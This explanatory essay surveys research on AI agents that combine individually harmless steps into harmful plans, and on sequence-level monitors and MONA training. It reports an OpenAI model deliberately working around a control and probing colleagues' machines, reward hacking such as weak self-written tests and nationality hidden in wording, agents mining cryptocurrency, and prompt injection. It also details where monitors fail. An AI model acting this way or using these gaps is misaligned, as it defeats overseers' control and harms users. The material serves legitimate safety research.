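OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides evidence for the second origin. The company had given a limited number of employees access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, the model was asked to solve a problem and tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. Nobody had asked for those solutions or split a harmful task into steps. OpenAI writes that "each step can look acceptable on its own" even though the sequence leads to a result that nobody would approve. The model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was deliberately working around a control, which is direct evidence that the steps belonged to a plan.

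OpenAI also points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of actions. Ten actions form 45 pairs, but 1,000 actions form 499,500, and judging each action separately leaves all of these pairs unchecked. Few of them will matter, but nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance for an agent that works on open-ended problems.

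OpenAI's account shows that an agent can produce such a plan during ordinary work, but OpenAI describes only a few incidents and doesn't say how often the model did this.

### Combinations that training finds

Training can reinforce a harmful combination of steps even if the agent didn't plan it. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-step version in which at least two steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the total reward, which is also how the key and the code are related.

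The paper's clearest example is a two-step programming task. A language model first writes tests for a program, and a second model rewards it if the tests are valid and correct. The first model then writes the program and gets a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. It gets no reward for writing tests that cover the whole problem.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. Its reward during training was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept separate. The simple tests were acceptable on their own because they were correct, and a poor program would have earned little reward if the tests had been thorough, so getting a high reward for poor work required both steps.

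The model becomes more likely to write simple tests because the reward for the program passes back to that earlier step, just as the value of the code passes back to the key. Methods that assign credit more accurately over long delays should therefore help an agent find harmful combinations as well as useful ones.

The model could also have cheated in a single step, by writing a program that simply returned the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues think such single-step cheating is often easier to detect, because a reviewer can find the whole problem in one place.

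In a second experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject them using only the rewritten text. The experiment used data constructed so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The trained model's decisions came to depend on nationality. Further analysis showed that the model first learned a strategy that required little coordination between the two steps, and later a better one that required more. This fits the earlier point that complementary steps are harder to discover than steps that help on their own.

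These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a harmful combination without anyone intending it, but they don't show how often it will. Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks so that such combinations would be rewarded. In the programming task, they also told the model to start as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn, and they believe this affected what it tried.

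There is also evidence from less artificial training. During the training described in *Let It Flow* (2025), an agent took unauthorised actions, including using the project's processors to mine cryptocurrency. *CheatBench* (2026) lists incidents and tests across the AI industry in which agents trained by reinforcement learning accessed information without permission or attacked outside systems. It also mentions a training run that Anthropic reversed after agents learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Some of these cases may have involved only one bad step, since a single answer full of disclaimers could earn the honesty reward. Others, such as the attacks on outside systems, probably required many steps, but some of those steps would have looked harmful even on their own.

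## How well do remedies that look beyond single steps work?

A sequence-level monitor is a safeguard that judges a request or action together with those that came before it. It can detect that one customer has asked for both the key and the code, which a clerk who hands out only keys could not. The monitor is meant to detect a harmful combination while someone is carrying it out. Developers can also train an agent so that it is less likely to learn such combinations.

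### What a monitor reads and when it decides

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by the choice of its view, cadence and scoring rule. The view is the part of the record the monitor reads, such as the latest message, the user's requests or the whole conversation so far. The cadence is when it gives a score, for example after every message or only after the agent's messages. The scoring rule turns what the monitor has read into a number, from 1 to 10 in their tests. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen.

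A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, and people can review only so many. Pramod and colleagues therefore allow at most 10% of harmless conversations to cause an alarm, and measure how many harmful ones the monitor catches within that limit.

Monitors that read more of the conversation also cost more to run. A monitor that reads only the newest message reads each message once. One that rereads the whole conversation after each of N messages reads 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 messages. For 30 messages of equal length, that is 465 instead of 30, and for 1,000 it is 500,500 instead of 1,000. Operators can save money by scoring only the agent's messages. Asking the monitor to write out its reasoning raises the cost, because it then produces 10 to 100 times as much text.

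### The harm window

An alarm also has to come at the right time, since nobody can get stolen data back. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a harm window in each harmful conversation, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a document that turns out to be in someone else's strongbox. At message 10 the agent announces that it will take the key from the owner's desk, and at message 17 it opens the box. The harm window runs from message 10 to message 17. A first alarm outside that window, such as at message 5 or message 18, gets no credit.

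In an example from the benchmark, a user leads an agent through a theft of financial data. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the user's contact at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. Drafting the email doesn't open it, because an unsent draft harms nobody. This window is unusually long compared with the median of 10 messages for such plans.

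The window is narrower when the steps really are harmless alone. If the agent had permission to hold the key, the window would open only when the agent committed to opening the box. In 423 of the 1,059 plans with a marked window, the agent makes no harmful commitment before the one that completes the plan, which makes these plans the most like the strongbox.

### Results on the misuse benchmark

The benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated conversations. They include 582 harmful plans split into separate requests, 582 versions with innocent requests mixed in, and 583 harmless tasks with a similar structure. Pramod and colleagues also test prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent in something it reads, such as an email. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 conversations and ignores it in 947.

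The table shows results, in per cent, for monitors built on Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters. Each figure uses the best threshold within the 10% budget, so the detection and timing figures can come from different thresholds.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split plans caught | First alarm in the window | Injections caught | First alarm in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
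| the agent's latest message | the agent's action | 78.4 | 33.4 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
| the whole conversation | the intent of all the tasks together | 95.6 | 16.6 | – | – |
| the whole conversation | the agent's latest action | 94.3 | 43.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| suspicious quotations from the conversation | the agent's conduct | 93.2 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 90.0 |

Reading the whole conversation instead of one message reduces the share of plans a monitor misses from about 22% to about 5%. The monitor that reads one message would probably do worse if every plan consisted entirely of harmless-looking steps.

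The poor timing comes almost entirely from early alarms. The monitor that judges intent raises its first alarm before the window in 57% of harmful plans, often in response to preparatory steps. In a sample of 21 early alarms, only one came when the conversation contained nothing harmful.

An early alarm on a harmful plan can still prevent the harm, so the timing scores understate how much protection these monitors give. Allowing alarms up to four messages early adds 14 to 27 percentage points to the scores. But an operator who stops the work early is acting on a prediction about what the user and the agent will do. Choosing the threshold in advance from separate harmless conversations lowers the timing scores on split plans by about 12 points on average.

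The dashes in the table mean the monitor had no usable threshold. It raised false alarms on at least 63% of conversations in which the agent ignored an injected instruction. The instruction is present whether or not the agent obeys it, so a monitor has to check what the agent does.

Even monitors that judge actions often raise false alarms when the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations but had the agent refuse at the point where the window would have opened. With most of the models tested, these monitors still flagged 28 to 48% of the copies.

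The models are recent, but few are among the most capable. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from 2026, caught 96% of the plans without added requests, and its first alarm fell in the window for 49%. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only 55%, partly because it gave whole-number scores, which left no usable threshold between 9, which produced too many false alarms, and 10, which produced none.

The conversations are also artificial. One model wrote all the agent's messages in the split plans and simulated the results of the agent's actions. Language models also marked where each of those windows opens, and two of them chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 cases. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results here don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

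### Lightweight monitors for split requests

The split plans come from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), by Yueh-Han Chen and co-authors. They rewrote harmful tasks as sequences of apparently innocent requests, which people then checked. Their monitor reads the growing list of requests but not the agent's replies. They counted an alarm as a success if it came at or before the request that makes the harm achievable.

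According to Pramod and colleagues, the 2025 study found that mixing in unrelated requests made harmful plans harder to recognise, but that monitors reading the whole sequence still worked well, even on cheap models. The newer benchmark broadly supports both findings. With Gemma 4, mixing in innocent requests lowered detection by 1 to 5 percentage points. Without added requests, a monitor built on a 2-billion-parameter model caught 88% of the plans, compared with 97% for one built on a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family.

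Pramod and colleagues also ran nine of the 2025 study's prompts on Gemma 4. Five stayed within the false-alarm budget and caught 93 to 95% of the split plans, though the first alarm fell in the window for only 6 to 26%. The other four, which included worked examples, gave the highest possible score to 10 to 31% of harmless conversations. On prompt injection, only one of the nine stayed within the budget, and it caught 22%. A monitor designed for split requests can therefore miss most attempts to cause the same harm by a different method.

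### Judging what an agent does on a computer

Actions on a computer can be harder to interpret than requests in plain language. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 52 harmful tasks to carry out by typing commands, such as disabling a firewall, and compared these with 52 ordinary harmful prompts, such as requests for fake news. Nine language models acted as agents and four as monitors. A monitor counted as successful if it called a task malicious at any step.

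The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks detected, averaged over the nine agents.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts | Computer tasks, with instruction and reasoning | Computer tasks, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94 | 76 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91 | 72 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96 | 78 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 81 | 69 |

In one case, an agent copied a user's pictures to another folder. The command could have been part of an ordinary backup, and a monitor that read only the command classified it as harmless. A monitor that also read the agent's reasoning flagged the copying, because the reasoning showed that it was preparation for taking the pictures without permission.

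In the last two columns, the monitor received the original instruction as well as the agent's reasoning, so the results don't test the reasoning alone. Because the instructions often stated the harmful purpose openly, an average detection rate of 77% looks poor. The final column also excludes tasks that the agent refused before doing anything.

Tian and colleagues also tried summarising each interaction and then combining the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. This improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the newer of the two monitors they tested.

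The study reports no false-alarm rates for these monitors. A monitor that called every task malicious would score 100% on this measure, so the differences between monitors could partly reflect how readily each raises an alarm. The monitors date from 2024 and 2025, and the study doesn't show what the stronger models of 2026 could do.

### OpenAI's monitor for long tasks

OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model and then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. Earlier controls blocked forbidden actions one at a time and asked the user to approve sensitive ones. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue.

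The company tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and that all the missed ones were low in severity. In one of these, the model explored other machines belonging to the person it was working for and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines used by other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but it timed out.

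OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks it replayed, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so a replay without an alarm could mean that nothing went wrong that time. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access several weeks earlier. This is encouraging, but violations could have gone unnoticed. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less, but doesn't say how often it interrupted them.

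Alerting the user makes sense when the agent introduced the harmful part of a plan. It wouldn't help if the user had split a harmful task into requests, because the alert would go to the person carrying out the plan.

### Training each step on approval

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes how an agent learns. Farquhar and colleagues stop later rewards from flowing backward to earlier steps. They reward each step for its immediate result and add an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be:

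credit for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must give this approval without seeing the step's results. The agent can then learn plans with many steps, but only if the overseer can see why each step is worth taking.

Suppose a trained agent earns 60 for each valuable item it brings back, and the code follows the key half the time. Getting the key earns nothing immediately. The table assumes the overseer's approval equals the gain the overseer expects and would want.

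| Situation | Ordinary credit for the key | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| the user owns the box, and the overseer expects the code to follow half the time | 30 | 30 |
| somebody else owns the box, and the overseer knows this | 30 | 0 |
| the user owns the box, but the overseer doesn't know that the code is available | 30 | 0 |

Because the overseer sees no use for the key, MONA prevents training from reinforcing a theft in the middle row, but it also prevents the agent from learning a good plan in the last row.

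Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards for each step. In the programming task described earlier, the model trained with MONA earned less reward than the ordinarily trained model, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests. Both models tried writing tests that were too simple, but only ordinary training reinforced this. The result held across ten training runs for each method.

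In the loan task, the ordinarily trained model made more correct decisions than is possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, that model's performance fell sharply. The same change had no effect on the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. A separate monitor checked the rewritten applications for mentions of nationality and found almost none from either model. The ordinary model passed on the information through small differences in wording, so the lack of alarms was not evidence of good behaviour.

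Both tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, and had only two steps. To test longer plans, the researchers used a small grid in which an agent's task was to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect two rewards. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box, while agents trained to consider rewards further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the short-sighted agent often failed. When it could consider a few more steps, it performed well again without cheating, even with large errors.

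### What MONA depends on and gives up

The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent learned to pass nationality to that model because this improved the decisions and therefore the agent's approval. An overseer who relies on expert forecasts could have the same problem. A forecaster might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the method was forbidden.

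MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, so developers have to divide the work into steps small enough to evaluate. An agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step. MONA removes only the incentive that comes from later rewards, so a model that already tends to make harmful plans for other reasons may continue to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate a drawback of MONA with a move that AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to experts, who recognised its brilliance only after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In Go, missing such moves would bring no compensating benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward only roughly measures what people want, a plan that nobody understands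 may be excellent, or it may merely score well. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests what happens when a trained model provides the approval. Heath first checked the original study's released data for neural-network agents in the camera task. Heath then trained new agents on approval from simple models, which predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating.

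| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best new run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but they don't come from independently repeating the training. The new agent didn't cheat, but it also usually failed to do anything useful, and an agent that can't complete the task has little chance to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly one run per setting. Longer training might have produced a useful agent or a cheating one, so it's unclear whether learned approval can replace exact approval.

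### Two legal rules about combinations

Lawmakers have also had to decide when acts that are permissible alone become unacceptable together. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, adding together any that they know one person made on the same day. Federal law also prohibits structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid such a report.

Each deposit may be legal, and the money may have been earned honestly, but the deposits are a crime if the person splits them up to avoid reports. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because the shop took in that much has done nothing wrong, although the bank's records could look the same in both cases. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year,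 but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to avoid the reports.

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows US officials to classify a collection of facts that are each unclassified, which is known as classification by compilation. Together, the facts must reveal an association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the separate facts don't reveal. For example, the delivery dates for several military bases might each be harmless to publish, while the full list would reveal a planned operation. The purpose of the person who compiles the list doesn't affect whether it can be classified.

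This rule is close to the interaction term for complementary steps, because it depends on what the combination adds to its parts. It works best when officials can recognise a dangerous combination from its contents. The structuring rule is better suited to combinations that innocent people often produce too, but it requires evidence of purpose. Courts can examine messages and hear witnesses before judging someone's purpose, while an AI monitor may have to judge it within seconds from a conversation alone.

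### Rare harm and false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for most real services. Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 tasks is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful tasks but also flags 10% of harmless ones. In 10 million tasks, it would raise 950 correct alarms and 999,900 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 1,050 would be correct.

For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise false alarms on only about 1 in 10,500 harmless tasks. The results above are far from showing that this is possible. With a false-alarm budget of 2%, Pramod and colleagues found a usable threshold for only one of six combinations of monitor and attack on Gemma 4. They also measured false alarms for split plans on only 525 harmless conversations. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in that sample, its true rate could be around 0.6%, about 60 times too high.

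An operator could have a more careful monitor check alarms before involving a person. This would help to the extent that the second monitor didn't flag the same innocent conversations as the first.

### Steps outside the monitor's view

A monitor can judge a combination of steps only if its records contain all of them. For tasks that one agent divides among several others, Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the agent that gives the instructions, because its record contains every request. An operator can do this only if it controls that agent. If a person divides the work among several accounts or companies, each operator's records may contain only a part that looks harmless.

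When a plan extends over a long time, an operator also has to decide how long to keep records and how much of them the monitor should reread. Giving the monitor more history isn't always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, while one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. Pramod and colleagues also cite research that found monitors often do better when they read less, which may explain why selected quotations worked well in the benchmark.

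Linking accounts and keeping longer records would help monitors find more of these combinations, but it would also expose much more of what innocent people ask for. Sharing records between companies would expose even more. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as a form of surveillance and point to the refused requests as an example of its harms. A person could have a conversation interrupted or sent to a human reviewer even though the agent had already declined to help.
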